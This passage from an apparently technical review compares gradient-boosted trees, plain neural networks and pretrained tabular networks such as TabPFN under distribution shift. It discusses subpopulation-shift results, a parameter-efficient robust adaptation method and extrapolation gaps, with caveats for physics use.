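Loza and colleagues tested no tree models, so their results cannot show whether pretrained networks lose less performance under shift than boosted trees do. Comparing their results with TableShift's would be unreliable, partly because the two studies use different measures and partly because their voting table has about 70,000 rows while TableShift's has 8,280. The loan task has only 278 test rows from the training groups, so small differences in performance loss on that task mean little. They also report that networks pretrained on real tables lost no less performance than those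 pretrained on artificial ones, but they count TabPFN among the former although it was pretrained on artificial tables.

Training set size is a further problem for physicists, who often train on millions of simulated events. One of the nine networks, Mitra, accepts at most 10,000 training rows. Another, LimiX, ran on a graphics processor with 47 GB of memory and still needed a reduced sample of the 11,807 rows in the childhood lead task.

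### Trees, plain networks and pretrained networks together

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, compared all three kinds of model on the same tables. They studied subpopulation shift, in which the same groups occur in training and in use but in different proportions. For each yes-or-no attribute, they formed four groups by combining the attribute with the label. They calculated the accuracy in each group, and the mean and lowest of the four.

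The first two columns below are averages over five datasets, on subjects such as bank marketing and credit card defaults. The other columns are for predicting income in Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Each model was tested twice in each state, once after training in that state and once after training in one of the other two.

| Model | Five tables, mean | Five tables, worst group | Same state, mean | Same state, worst group | Other state, mean | Other state, worst group |
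|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 72.1% | 44.7% | 77.9% | 63.7% | 77.2% | 62.6% |
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% | 79.1% | 66.1% | 78.2% | 64.3% |
| CatBoost | 72.8% | 46.0% | 78.9% | 65.4% | 78.0% | 64.1% |
| TabPFN | 73.8% | 47.9% | 79.6% | 66.8% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN, adapted | 79.3% | 72.6% | 79.2% | 71.1% | 78.5% | 68.3% |

Without adaptation, the models perform similarly. Across the five tables, TabPFN is about one point ahead of the trees, which are about one point ahead of the plain network. The gaps can be larger on individual tables. On the bank marketing data, the plain network's worst-group accuracy is 42.0% and XGBoost's is 33.9%, while on a table of census incomes XGBoost leads 52.6% to 45.3%.

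The income results include a control that many physics studies lack, models trained in the same state where they were tested. Training in another state lowered mean accuracy by 1.5 points for TabPFN, 1.0 for XGBoost, 0.9 for CatBoost and 0.7 for the plain network. The most accurate models lost the most accuracy, but the trees and TabPFN were still about a point more accurate than the plain network. Some differences between states were larger than these average losses. In Massachusetts, XGBoost was 4.3 points less accurate when trained in Arizona than when trained in Massachusetts, but in Michigan it was 2.2 points more accurate when trained in Massachusetts than when trained in Michigan.

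The gain in Michigan probably comes from how performance is measured. The measure weights four groups equally, and two of them contain only people with high incomes. A model trained on data from a richer state labels more people as high earners, so it does better on those two groups.

Adapting TabPFN made a far larger difference than the choice of model. Kim and colleagues grouped similar training rows without knowing the real groups, then trained 0.016% of TabPFN's weights to do well on the worst of these groups. This training changed how much the network relies on each labelled row and took about 24 seconds per result. Worst-group accuracy rose by 24.6 points on the five tables and by 4.2 points when the model came from another state. The method also worked on four other pretrained networks.

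This supports the view that networks can be built to resist at least one kind of shift. But some of the gain may come from moving the cut. Each group contains only one label, so the worst group is often one with the rarer label, which an ordinary classifier tends to miss. A physicist can accept more rare events by lowering the cut on any classifier, including a BDT, but the trees in the table had no such adjustment. The definition of the groups may also explain why robust training helped here but not in the 2022 study, where each group contained both labels. The method also assumes that every group appears in the training data, so it would not help with a type of event that the simulation gets wrong everywhere.

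### Regions missing from the training data

In some shifts, the new examples fall where the training data have none. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that LightGBM lost more R² in such gaps than a model built from smooth curves. This additive model sums curves for single inputs and for pairs of inputs, and it learns them by the same kind of step-by-step training as a network. On 100 ordinary regression tables, where the task is to predict a number, it ranked 11th of 29 models.

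The additive model did better under the shift although it was not among the leaders before it, an exception to the pattern in TableShift. The 95% interval for its average advantage, measured in lost R², runs from 0.05 to 0.49, but results varied a lot between tables. On a table of concrete strengths, the additive model lost 0.19 and LightGBM lost 0.46, while on a table of weather forecasts the additive model lost 0.87 and LightGBM lost 0.20.

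The search for hard regions may have favoured the additive model. For most tables, the study measured difficulty with a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the answers of similar training rows and so, like a tree, cannot predict a value outside the range of its training answers. Regions where it predicts poorly are therefore likely to be hard for LightGBM too, whereas the additive model's smooth curves may continue across the gap. The study began with 40 tables and dropped those where both models failed or where the removed region was too easy. It covers only tables with numerical inputs and numerical predictions, so it offers little evidence about how well a classifier ranks events.
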